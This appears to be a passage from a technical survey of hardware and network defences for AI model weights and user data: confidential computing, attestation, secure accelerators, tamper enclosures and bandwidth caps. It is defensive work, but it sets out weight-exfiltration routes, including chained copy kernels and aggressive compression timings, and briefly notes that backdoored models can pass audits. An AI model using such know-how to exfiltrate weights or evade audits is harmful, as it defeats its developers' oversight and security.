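AWS takes a different approach with its Nitro System, which moves most of the hypervisor's work onto dedicated cards. AWS says its staff cannot log in to these servers or read customers' memory. That would protect against curious administrators, but the customer still has to trust a system that the cloud provider designed and runs, whereas the assurances for an Intel or AMD confidential virtual machine come from a chipmaker that doesn't operate the data centre.

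### What has to be trusted

Confidential computing takes the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the management controller and the administrators out of the trusted computing base. A good deal stays in it:

- the CPU, its microcode and the module that isolates virtual machines
- everything inside the virtual machine, including a full operating system, NVIDIA's driver, CUDA and the program that serves the model
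- the GPU and the firmware of its internal processors
- the manufacturers' factories, signing keys and attestation services

The virtual machine is probably the weakest item on this list. It holds the data before the GPU receives it and has full control over the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who breaks into it does not need to attack the GPU. Gu and colleagues list twelve papers reporting flaws in AMD's and Intel's isolation of virtual machines.

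The threat model excludes denial of service by the host, so the design does nothing for availability. It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package, which are well within the abilities of the attacker that the SL5 draft describes. Commercial confidential computing therefore protects well against a dishonest administrator, but only partly against a state with access to the building.

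### Caliptra, a root of trust that outsiders can read

Everything above depends on the first code that runs on each chip, which customers normally cannot inspect. Even Gu and colleagues could not determine which of the H100's internal processors produces its attestation reports, because NVIDIA's talk and patents conflict.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra to address this problem. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that a chip maker can build into a CPU, GPU or other chip. Its specification, circuit design and firmware are public. It consists of a small processor with its own memory and encryption circuits, separate from the rest of the chip.

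When the chip powers on, Caliptra's permanent code derives an identity key from a secret stored in the chip's fuses. It checks the signature on its own firmware, then combines the firmware's fingerprint with the secret to produce the next key. If someone changes the firmware, this next key changes and no longer matches the certificates issued for the old one. Caliptra then records the fingerprints of the chip's other firmware and signs reports about them.

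Caliptra's design is public, so outsiders can check it for mistakes. But they cannot tell from the published circuits whether a particular chip contains them, because someone could modify the chip during manufacture, as Thiergart and colleagues fear. The chip maker also designs everything around Caliptra, including any protection for HBM.

### Three services and what their users can verify

Apple, Google and Cohere offer AI services that are supposed to hide users' data from the company running them. The services differ in how much a user can check.

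Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. As Apple described it in 2024, the whole server is the protected environment, rather than a confidential virtual machine inside an untrusted host, and administrators cannot log in remotely. The user's device encrypts each request to the keys of particular servers, and it accepts only servers that attest to running software listed in a public log. Apple cannot remove an entry from this log without being noticed, and it publishes the software so that researchers can examine it. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, which makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

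Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for features on phones. The phone checks the attestation of a server in a confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware, then opens an encrypted session with it. That server passes the request to models running on Google's TPUs. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system for Google and concluded that it strongly limits exposure of user data unless Google as an organisation decides otherwise. The design can stop a rogue employee, but Google could still override it because it makes the accelerators, writes the software and runs the data centres.

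Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the service combines an Intel or AMD confidential virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Each customer gets a dedicated deployment. Cohere has registered the approved fingerprints with an Intel attestation service, which checks the virtual machine against them at boot.

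| Service | What the user's side can check | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | The server runs software from a public log, which researchers can examine | Apple's chips, keys and manufacturing |
| Private AI Compute | The first server's attestation | Google's TPUs and the rest of its system |
| Model Vault | A report on hardware, software and security policies | Cohere's serving software, until it publishes the code |

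Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner notes that it is not entirely clear whether verification happens on every request or only when the machine boots. A report made at boot and reused for later answers would be much weaker evidence than a new report for each answer. If the customer's software could send a random number with each request and find that number in the signed report, that would settle the question.

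Cohere also plans to release its full serving software as open source. Until then, a customer can confirm that the software has the approved fingerprint but has little way to find out what the software does with a prompt.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

These services mainly protect a user's data from the company that runs the model. When a customer wants to run a model on its own machines, the model's owner needs to protect the weights from the customer. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a proposed solution from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. Its Weight Custody Manifest lets the owner sign a list of conditions that a machine must meet before it can decrypt the weights.

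The customer's machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. It then produces an attestation that ties together the challenge, a fingerprint of the software it is running, and a new key for receiving secrets. The broker checks that the certificates and signatures are valid, that none have been revoked, and that the evidence is recent. If everything meets the owner's conditions, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only that software on that machine can decrypt it. Another machine with a copy of the evidence could not decrypt the model's key, because it lacks the receiving key.

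The owner can withdraw access later if conditions change. This presumably prevents only future releases of the key, since a machine that has already loaded the weights no longer needs to request it.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers. The public test suite provides weaker evidence, because all 91 of its checks use made-up certificates and it skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing it shows that the code follows the protocol, but an owner would still have to test the hardware. The standard is only a developer preview, and it comes from a company with an interest in its adoption.

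The broker also cannot distinguish a chip's own signatures from those of an attacker who has extracted its signing key, which is a basic limit of attestation. Pogorelec notes that physical attacks on confidential computing chips are well documented and that OPAQUE does not claim to have solved them.

### Measured code and honest code

Attestation shows which code a machine loaded, but not whether that code can be trusted. Suppose an approved model server writes every prompt to a log that its developer can read. The server's fingerprint will still match the approved list, the model owner will release the key, and every signature will be valid. The user is protected only if someone trustworthy has read the source code and confirmed that it produces the program with that fingerprint.

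A trustworthy program can also run in a badly configured machine. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine that has already passed attestation, and read the data as the machine's most privileged user. Their system checks each application separately before releasing keys to it, so access to the virtual machine is not enough to obtain them. They also disable the operating system's functions for copying a program's memory.

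A check at startup also provides little evidence about what happens later. If an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program after it has started, the startup report will still show no problem.

Some researchers want attestation to cover the model as well as the machine, an approach called property attestation. A customer might want to know that a model scored well on a safety test, or that a developer trained it on a particular dataset, while the developer keeps the weights and data secret.

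*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) implements a version for large language models on an Intel CPU and an H100. Software inside a confidential virtual machine fingerprints the inputs to an operation, such as training, a test or a conversation. It then runs the operation, fingerprints the outputs, and has the hardware sign the results.

A large training dataset does not fit in the protected memory, so it stays on a disk that the host can alter. Training software reads the records in random order, so an ordinary fingerprint of the data would differ each time. Their system fingerprints each record as it is used and combines the results so that the order does not matter, much as numbers give the same sum in any order. This added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. They also used a verification tool to check that an attacker could not forge evidence under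 their threat model, but that check covers the protocol and assumes that the chips are sound.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) applies a similar idea to a company that keeps its weights secret but uses an open-source server. An audit program first tests the model inside a confidential virtual machine and records the score with a fingerprint of the weights. When the server loads weights, it fingerprints them too and includes that fingerprint in its attestation. A customer who has checked the server's code can then compare the two fingerprints to confirm that the model answering questions is the one that was tested.

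The customer still has to decide how much to rely on the score. A model with a planted backdoor of the kind that Banerjee and Aarne describe could pass the test, because the test questions would be unlikely to contain the trigger.

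## Designs for accelerators that trust neither host nor handler

Commercial confidential computing still relies on the CPU to hide the virtual machine that controls the GPU, and it does not cover attackers who open the GPU's package. Several groups have designed accelerators that would not need to trust the host, or that would protect their contents from anyone who physically holds them. These designs range from modified firmware on a real chip to ideas on paper, so some of their claims deserve much more confidence than others.

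### What the SL5 draft asks of an accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, taps the cables or attacks the chip itself. They set out these requirements for accelerators in a weight enclave:

- The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host can reach, and an administrator with full control of the host cannot override it.
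- A separate secure component stores the keys, including an identity key that the manufacturer puts into the chip. The host cannot read them.
- Accelerators verify each other's identity and encrypt everything they exchange, without relying on the host to vouch for either side.
- The chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and only signed kernels. Kernels are the small programs that carry out steps such as a matrix multiplication. The draft calls them operators.
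- Tamper protection covers every place where secret data is unencrypted, including the compute cores and the memory, and not just the component that holds the keys.

NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short on memory isolation and code checking, because both depend on the CPU's TEE.

Before accepting a delivery, the buyer must test a sample of the accelerators. The tests check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They would catch a feature that doesn't work, but probably not a backdoor hidden in a few chips outside the sample. The buyer still has to trust the manufacturer and its signing key.

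### One encrypted tensor, in and out

A tensor is an array of numbers, such as an encoded prompt or the weights of one layer. Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to cut off the host's access before decrypting an incoming tensor, and to finish encrypting the result before restoring access.

They point to a working example from Huawei's research centre in Zurich and the university ETH Zurich. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, describe a design for the Ascend 910A, one of Huawei's data-centre accelerators. What appears to be the same design was the subject of a 2025 conference paper by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, *GUARDAIN*, which gives more detail. A user's prompt passes through the system as follows:

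1. The user's browser splits the prompt into tokens, encrypts them with a key it shares with the chip, and sends them to the host. The host copies them into the accelerator's HBM. It can still read that memory, but it finds only encrypted data there.
2. The host tells the chip to run the model. The chip's task scheduler intercepts the command and has the memory manager remove the host's access to the prompt, the weights and the working space.
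3. The scheduler waits for the memory manager to confirm this. If the host interrupts the process, the confirmation doesn't arrive and decryption doesn't start.
4. The chip checks the list of tasks that the host has queued. It then checks the prompt's authentication tag and decrypts the prompt in place.
5. The compute cores run the model and write the result to memory that the host cannot reach.
6. The chip encrypts the result with the user's key. Only then does it restore the host's access to that part of memory, so that the host can copy the result out.
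7. The chip overwrites the old prompt with zeros and reopens its memory for the next one.

The weights are locked and decrypted only once. They stay that way until the host unloads the model or the chip resets.

A hostile host might try to get around this by assigning the output to the same memory as the weights. The host or the user might then find weights there when the chip reopened the output area. The memory manager prevents this by recording every region in use and refusing to allocate one twice.

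### How Ascend-CC removes the CPU from the trusted computing base

NVIDIA's design requires trust in everything inside the confidential virtual machine. In Ascend-CC, the equivalent software runs on the untrusted host and handles only encrypted data. Ascend-CC's trusted computing base consists only of the accelerator and its firmware.

The model's owner and the user each agree on a separate key with the chip, and neither learns the other's key. The chip derives its side of each exchange from a secret that the manufacturer fused into it. During the exchange, the chip also attests to its firmware version, so either party can refuse old or altered firmware.

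The host still learns how many layers the model has and how they connect, because it needs the model's layout to build the list of tasks. The owner can replace the layers' names with random strings, but cannot hide the structure.

Dhar and colleagues also mention two earlier designs that trust nothing on the host. One is for FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips. The other, for an accelerator made by Graphcore, needs extensive hardware changes and cannot run models interactively. Ascend-CC needed only about 2,000 lines of changes to firmware and other software, and programmers can keep using the PyTorch framework.

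### How permitted operations can leak data in combination

Even when the data is encrypted and the kernels are signed, the host still controls what the chip does next. A hostile host could queue a copy from the weights to the output area, and the chip would then encrypt the weights and send them to the user, who might be working with the host. The chip would permit each step because most jobs involve copying memory and returning results to the user.

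Banning the copy operation would not help much, because multiplying a matrix of weights by the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) also copies them, and no model can run without matrix multiplication. The protection therefore has to cover sequences of operations.

Thiergart and colleagues see two promising answers, and Ascend-CC demonstrates one, verifying the order of the tasks. The model's owner computes a tag for each kernel and one for the whole sequence. When the host loads the model, it chooses a memory address for each kernel and writes a queue of tasks that point to those addresses. The user's software receives the list of addresses and the sequence tag, and approves both using the key it shares with the chip.

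Once the memory is locked, the chip reads the addresses from the queue and compares them with the approved list. This catches any task that the host has added, removed or moved. The chip then decrypts the kernels at those addresses and recomputes the sequence tag, which catches any kernel substituted at an approved address. It decrypts the weights only if both checks pass. The host cannot change the queue afterwards because it has already lost access to it.

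This doesn't protect against a mistake in an approved kernel. If the owner's code accidentally copied weights into the output, the chip would still run it. Dhar and colleagues leave that case out of scope. They also allow only one user on a chip at a time. With two users, a dishonest model owner could write kernels that copy one user's data into an accomplice's output.

The other approach is to fuse many small steps into one large kernel and verify that it cannot leak data, alone or combined with other permitted kernels. The host then has fewer pieces to rearrange. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a company could do this without the chip vendor's help, though its own engineering would become more complicated. That is only partly true, because something on the chip still has to reject every other kernel. Their draft gives that job to the accelerator, whose firmware the vendor controls.

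Both answers work best when a company runs the same computation millions of times, as when serving a finished model. For training, Dhar and colleagues combine the forward pass, the gradient calculation and the weight update into one fixed sequence, which the owner has to prepare in advance. Interpretability research would be harder, because researchers may want to extract different internal values from a model several times a day, and each change would need a new approval. Extracting these values also looks a lot like a leak. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either answer is practical for training, fine-tuning and interpretability.

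### What Ascend-CC costs

Dhar and colleagues compared their system with an unmodified Ascend 910A. The slowdown was smaller when the chip did more computing for each byte it encrypted or decrypted. For GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, the slowdown was 16% with 50 input tokens and 0.91% with 2,000. For versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 7 to 13 billion parameters, it was generally below 0.1%. Training a language model with 162 million parameters took 0.16% longer.

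Loading a model is slower, because the chip has to lock, check and decrypt all the weights. This added about 0.17 seconds for GPT-Neo, or 50% to 71% of its normal loading time. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama, changing the host's access rights alone took about 7 seconds when the chip handled memory in 4-kilobyte pages. With one-gigabyte pages, the change took about 15 microseconds per page, which makes that delay negligible. Users would rarely notice either delay, because an operator usually keeps a model loaded.

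These figures are for a model that fits on one chip with 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 32 such chips, constantly exchanging partial results. The chip's general-purpose cores can encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes per second, about a tenth of the 60 gigabytes (480 gigabits) per second that the link between Ascend chips can carry. Dhar and colleagues accept that splitting a model across chips would require dedicated encryption hardware, which Blackwell already has in its NVLink connections.

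The conference's reviewers were concerned that the models were small. Dhar and colleagues replied that the relative slowdown would shrink further with larger models, since these spend more of their time computing. This is convincing for a larger model on a larger chip, but not for a model spread over many chips. The reviewers also noted that the code is not public, so the results will be hard to reproduce.

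Dhar and colleagues argue that physical access does not help a cloud provider attack Ascend-CC, because everything that enters or leaves the chip is encrypted. This encryption protects against tapped cables but not against someone who reads the HBM inside the package, where the weights are unencrypted, and the design has no tamper sensors. Side channels and denial of service are also out of scope. Users of Ascend-CC therefore do not have to trust the host, but they must still partly trust whoever has the machine.

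### ACAI and sNPU

*ACAI*, by Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, is one of two other academic designs that keep some trust in the CPU. In Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, the hardware checks every memory access against a table of who may use each block. *ACAI* extends these checks to accelerators connected over PCIe. Each accelerator proves its identity and is then assigned to exactly one confidential virtual machine. The system also keeps the accelerator's view of memory identical to the virtual machine's, because a hostile hypervisor could otherwise direct the accelerator to someone else's data.

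ACAI's main benefit is that the accelerator can access the virtual machine's memory directly. Each transfer needs one copy, and hardware handles the encryption, whereas staging buffers of the kind NVIDIA uses need three copies and two rounds of encryption in software. The user still has to trust the virtual machine's operating system and drivers, as well as Arm's monitor software.

*sNPU* deals with accelerators built into the same chip as the CPU, as in phones. Feng, Feng and colleagues wanted confidential and ordinary tasks to run side by side on one accelerator. One task could then read what another has left in the scratchpad, a small, fast memory next to the compute cores. To prevent this, they add a bit to each line of the scratchpad that marks it as secure or not, and the hardware stops an ordinary task from reading a secure line.

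The accelerator's cores also pass intermediate results to each other over a network on the chip. A hostile scheduler could place an attacker's task on a core that receives these results. Trusted software therefore checks that the cores are arranged as the task requires, for example in a two-by-two square rather than a row of four. This software runs in the CPU's secure world, so the design still has to trust the CPU. Feng and colleagues leave out physical attacks and side channels.

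| Design | What it trusts on the host | How far it has got | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend-CC | Nothing | Modified firmware on a commercial chip | Generally under 0.1% for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters |
| ACAI | A confidential virtual machine and Arm's monitor | Arm's simulator, plus a port to an older board | On average 43.5% with a GPU and 12.1% with an FPGA |
| sNPU | The CPU's secure world | A prototype circuit on an FPGA | No slowdown from its checks, under 1% more hardware |

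The overheads are not directly comparable because each team used different workloads. ACAI's figures are also estimates, since no CPU with the Arm feature was available to test. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA* that the architecture still lacks available hardware and firmware for confidential work on accelerators.

*SecNPU* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another accelerator that does not depend on the CPU's protections. The project's slides list hardware attacks and a malicious operating system among the threats the design covers. The accelerator exists as a circuit design, and the team measured its speed in a simulator. Commercially, NVIDIA now advertises a mode called Confidential Bare Metal on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page. Buyers should ask whether this mode still relies on the CPU's TEE.

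### Enclosures that reveal tampering or respond to it

None of the three designs in the table would stop a well-equipped attacker from opening the package. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) surveys ways to surround an accelerator with a protective enclosure, which could be as small as one chip or as large as a rack.

A tamper-evident enclosure makes it hard to break in without leaving a trace. Inspectors of nuclear materials use seals and round-the-clock cameras for this purpose, and data centres usually have the cameras already. Such an enclosure needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so it would be quicker to build. It is enough to deter an owner from secretly altering thousands of chips, because inspectors would probably notice some of the damage. It is much less useful against the theft of model weights, because inspectors would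 discover the theft after the thief had the copy.

A tamper-responding enclosure acts during the attack. One type has a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. Drilling through the wall changes the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, and a sensor detects the change within milliseconds. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, unusual temperatures and sudden voltage changes. A battery keeps the sensors running when someone unplugs the machine.

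How the enclosure should respond to tampering depends on what it protects. To keep weights secret, it has to delete the keys and any unencrypted data. Each accelerator could also send a regular signal that all is well. If the signal stops, the operator knows to investigate that accelerator and not to put it back into service.

Another option is to derive the key from the enclosure. A physically unclonable function turns tiny manufacturing differences, such as variations in a mesh's electrical properties, into a secret number. Damaging the mesh changes the number, so the chip can no longer decrypt its data. This method works without a battery, but producing the key can take seconds, and an attacker may be able to read the key from the chip's circuits while it is in use. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest combining the method with active sensors.

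Small devices with strong enclosures have existed for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost matters a great deal for model weights, because a successful attack on one machine may be enough to steal them.

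### A secure processor beside the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne's main proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), also uses such an enclosure. It would let an AI developer prove to a regulator or a foreign government that it is following agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, without revealing its code or weights. The potential attacker in this design is the chip's owner.

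The system adds a guarantee processor, a small secure computer that observes the accelerator's work and signs a statement about whether that work followed the rules. Its design would be public so both sides could examine it. One version guards against a hidden backdoor by using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the answer that at least two of them give. New rules would take effect only if parties named in advance approved them.

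The guarantee processor could sit beside the accelerator or on the same chip, where its signals would be hardest to tamper with. In the version that Petrie and Aarne describe in most detail, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor before reaching the accelerator, so it can monitor or block them even if the accelerator's internal workings can't be trusted. It also controls the keys for communication with other accelerators, so it can identify which machines are working together.

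This arrangement would also help with ordinary confidentiality, because everything that leaves the enclosure would be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption and authentication take about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion simple operations per second, and its NVLink connections carry 900 billion bytes per second. Encrypting that traffic would take 67.5 trillion operations per second, or about 3% of the chip's capacity. Encrypting all traffic to HBM, at 3 trillion bytes per second, would take about 11%. These rough figures cover only the arithmetic and exclude any delay while a core waits for data.

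Nobody has built the complete system. Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that measures an accelerator's power consumption. These measurements are useful for recognising types of work, but the prototype is far from a processor that controls everything entering the chip.

### Cooling, repairs and false alarms

An enclosure makes it harder to remove heat. A single Blackwell B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, so a sealed box around it would overheat within moments. The protective layer could go between the chip and its cooling plate if it were very thin and conducted heat well. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer heat to a second loop outside. Air cooling is harder because it needs openings, though a metal foam could let air through while blocking any straight path for a probe. These designs are plausible but untested on accelerators at this scale.

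Repairs are a more serious problem, because technicians should not be able to open an enclosure once it is sealed. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of accelerators fail each year. In a sealed rack of 72, about 13 would have failed after four years. The manufacturer could include spares, which Petrie and Aarne think would work for a rack where every accelerator connects through central switches. In a grid like the one Google uses for its TPUs, each chip passes data to its neighbours, so one failure disrupts the routes around it. Smaller enclosures waste less when something breaks, but each needs its own sensors and has to fit one product.

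More sensors make it harder to break in undetected, but if any one of them can trigger a response, each also adds its own false alarms. If the response is to delete a key that the owner can supply again, a false alarm leads to a restart and an inspection. Under some proposals, the response would instead destroy the accelerator with a surge of voltage, or with permanent connections built into the chip that make it unusable. Petrie and Aarne would use destruction only to enforce promises about future use, which an owner could otherwise break by disabling the guarantee processor. A company protecting its own weights has no such need and would do better to erase keys. There is also a political dispute over who else might be able to trigger permanent destruction.

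### Lead times and vendors' consent

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new security hardware to all leading accelerators. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

The full period matters for an international agreement, since a developer could keep using older chips without the guarantee. A company that wants to protect one weight enclave only has to wait for the first suitable chips. If a manufacturer began at the end of 2026, those might arrive between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is therefore possible but leaves little room for delay. Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to put their requirements into purchasing contracts while a chip is still being designed, and list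 as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

Vendors may not agree to support these designs. Current accelerators accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so even a software change needs the manufacturer's cooperation. Ascend-CC had Huawei's cooperation because its designers included Huawei staff, but an AI company that uses NVIDIA's chips would have to persuade NVIDIA.

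Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card instead, since other companies can make one and Amazon already uses its own cards with NVIDIA's NVL72 racks. A card can encrypt and monitor traffic between servers, but not everything the host sends to the accelerator inside the same server. They also consider a plug-in module that reads the accelerator's memory over PCIe. This would be easier to install, but an attacker might be able to feed it false readings. Retrofitting would save years but give weaker protection against someone who can rearrange the hardware.

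### Computing on data that the chip cannot read

Fully homomorphic encryption keeps data secret even if the chip is untrusted, because the data stays encrypted throughout the computation and only the user can decrypt the result. An attacker could take over the host, open the chip package and read every byte of memory without learning the prompt.

In a toy version, a user hides the number 5 by adding 100 and hides 7 by adding 200. The chip receives 105 and 207, adds them and returns 312. The user subtracts 300 and gets 12, the correct sum, although the chip never saw 5, 7 or 12. This trick works only for addition, but real schemes also support multiplication, and the two operations together are enough to approximate everything a neural network computes.

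Real schemes also hide each value with a little random noise, which grows with every operation and would eventually make the answer wrong. The chip therefore has to refresh the encrypted values regularly, which is one of the slowest steps. Encrypted values also take up far more memory than the originals. Specialised accelerators speed up the underlying arithmetic.

Jayashankar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cinnamon*, simulated a group of chips designed to compute on encrypted data. They estimated that the chips would run BERT, a small language model from 2018, on an encrypted input in 1.67 seconds, compared with 17 hours on a CPU. A modern accelerator takes milliseconds when the input is not encrypted.

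The standard version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, so a trillion-parameter model is about 9,000 times larger. If the time grew in proportion, the same hardware would need about four hours for one pass through the larger model, and a chatbot usually needs a pass for every token it writes. More chips and better methods would reduce the time, but this slowdown is far larger than the under 0.1% that Dhar and colleagues measured. They too consider homomorphic encryption impractical for their purpose.

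It also does not automatically protect the weights. Usually, the user encrypts the prompt but the chip works with readable weights, so a thief who opened the package could still take the model. The owner could encrypt the weights too, but decrypting the answer would then require secrets from both parties, who would need a more complicated scheme to avoid revealing those secrets to each other.

Secrecy also does not prove that the result is correct. In the toy example, a faulty or dishonest chip could return 313 instead of 312. The user would subtract 300, get 13 and have no reason to suspect an error. An authentication tag like the one on NVIDIA's encrypted messages cannot solve this, because it would reject any change to the encrypted data, including the computation the user asked for. An operator could also save money by running a smaller model than the one the user paid for.

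The chip could supply a mathematical proof that it did the right computation, but producing the proof adds a lot of work to an already slow process. Running the job on two machines and comparing the decrypted answers would catch most random faults, but not an operator who controls both machines and changes both answers in the same way.

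## Calculations for limiting how fast weights can leave

An attacker who obtains the right key, or finds a flaw in the right firmware, can defeat most of the designs described so far. A limit on outgoing data relies on the size of the weights instead of a secret. The hardware cap that Thiergart and colleagues require for weight enclaves should hold even if an intruder has every password and key in the building and nobody notices the theft.

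*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, explains the principle. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network, whatever method they used.

### How long a theft would take

The time needed to remove a model is its size in bits divided by the cap:

time = (number of parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ cap

A trillion parameters at one byte each come to 8 trillion bits. Transferring them out takes about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s (a million bits per second) and about 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s.

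The cap must also leave enough bandwidth for the model's output. A model writes text by choosing one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. A choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits, so a 1 Mbit/s link can carry about 59,000 tokens a second. That is enough for nearly 12,000 people reading continuously at five tokens a second.

Ordinary text is predictable, so software can usually encode it in far fewer than 17 bits per token. If it needed only 3, for example, the same 59,000 tokens per second would fit through a cap of 0.18 Mbit/s, and the theft would take about 17 months. An intruder who took over the compression software could not steal the weights any faster, because the cap would still limit the number of bits the link carries.

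### Compression, model size and tolerated leaks

Companies compress models in ways that keep them fast to run, but a thief can use slower, cruder methods and repair the damage later by retraining. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this on small open models in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits per parameter, the score was 48.4%.

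A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, although it got only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink to 0.1 bits. That figure is much less certain because they based it on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test the model's answers.

For a model with a trillion parameters, these levels of compression would give the following times.

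| Bits per parameter | At 1 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93 days | 22 hours |
| 4 | 46 days | 11 hours |
| 1.15 | 13 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. A cheaper measure is to hide a watermark in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. The watermark survived further training, but they did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark may help an owner find out which site leaked the weights, but only after the theft.

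The time needed to send out a model's weights is proportional to the model's size. At 1 Mbit/s, ten trillion parameters at one byte each would take two and a half years, and 100 billion would take nine days. A company that keeps a small, nearly as capable version in the same enclave should therefore base the bandwidth cap on the small one.

An owner can also calculate the cap from the largest leak it would tolerate. If no more than a tenth of the model may leave in a year, and a thief can compress it to 1.15 bits per parameter, the cap has to be about 3,600 bits per second, or roughly 210 tokens per second. That is very little for a company whose researchers depend on the model.

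A higher cap is acceptable if the company can detect a theft quickly. At a cap of 1 Mbit/s, an intruder who goes unnoticed for 30 days could take 2.6 trillion bits. That is a third of the weights at one byte each, or more than two complete copies at 1.15 bits each.

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. An owner could try to exploit this by regularly rearranging the weights in a way that doesn't affect the model's answers, so that pieces taken on different days would not fit together. But Brown and colleagues found a way to undo one such rearrangement for a single layer that takes little compute, although rebuilding a whole model this way was much harder.

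Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose a number for the cap based on the size of its model and its threat model.

### Enforcing the cap outside the servers

Ordinary network equipment lets an administrator set a speed limit, but an intruder with the administrator's password could raise it. A hardware cap has to be one that such an intruder cannot change. The simplest version is a single outgoing link whose transmitter cannot run faster than the cap. Another is a separate device that limits the speed of that link and accepts no commands from inside the enclave.

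Software on the servers gives weaker protection. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a prototype that measures traffic between servers to check whether a data centre is training models or only running them. A program on each server reported that server's traffic every 15 seconds. An intruder who controlled the server could falsify these reports, so the design requires the data centre's owner to attest that nobody has tampered with the reports.

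The control in NIST's catalogue that covers the cap also calls for regular tests. A tester with full control of the servers can send data out as fast as possible and measure how much arrives. This is much simpler than trying to show that an accelerator's isolation has no flaws, but it does not reveal whether data can leave the building by other routes.

### One-way links and encrypted disks

A one-way link, or data diode, lets data travel in only one direction. Typically, one end can only send light and the other can only detect it. Garland Technology, which sells data diodes, points out that the hardware, rather than a firewall rule or software setting, enforces the direction. Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks* describes using a separate one-way path for each direction where traffic has to flow both ways.

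An enclave could therefore have a fast link for incoming prompts, training data and signed code, and a slow, capped link for answers. On an ordinary connection, the receiver confirms what has arrived, and an intruder could hide stolen data in those confirmations. A diode on the incoming link blocks them, but the sender then has to send extra copies in case a message is lost, or wait for a confirmation over the capped link.

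Diodes often carry monitoring data from an isolated network to an outside security team. Monitoring data leaving a weight enclave would have to share the 1 Mbit/s cap with the model's answers. A full record of a busy cluster's traffic would exceed that limit, so the security team would have to work inside the enclave or rely on summaries.

Anything too large for the cap has to leave on encrypted disks. A courier who carries one terabyte a day moves data at an average of 93 Mbit/s, far faster than the link, so the disks are a large exception to the cap. Encryption won't protect them from an intruder who already has the keys. In that case, their safety depends on guards, records and a second person checking what leaves. These steps are slow and visible, so they are harder to abuse from a distance than a network connection.

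### What Anthropic has deployed

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, among more than 100 security measures for its Claude Opus 4 model. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, and unusual traffic can trigger a block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would struggle to remove the weights before being detected. In its full report, Anthropic called the controls experimental and a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

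Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still listed the controls, describing them as network-level restrictions that make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The SL5 draft is more ambitious, because its cap should work even if detection fails. Anthropic also did not intend its protections to stop state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Neither the announcement nor the risk report gives a rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

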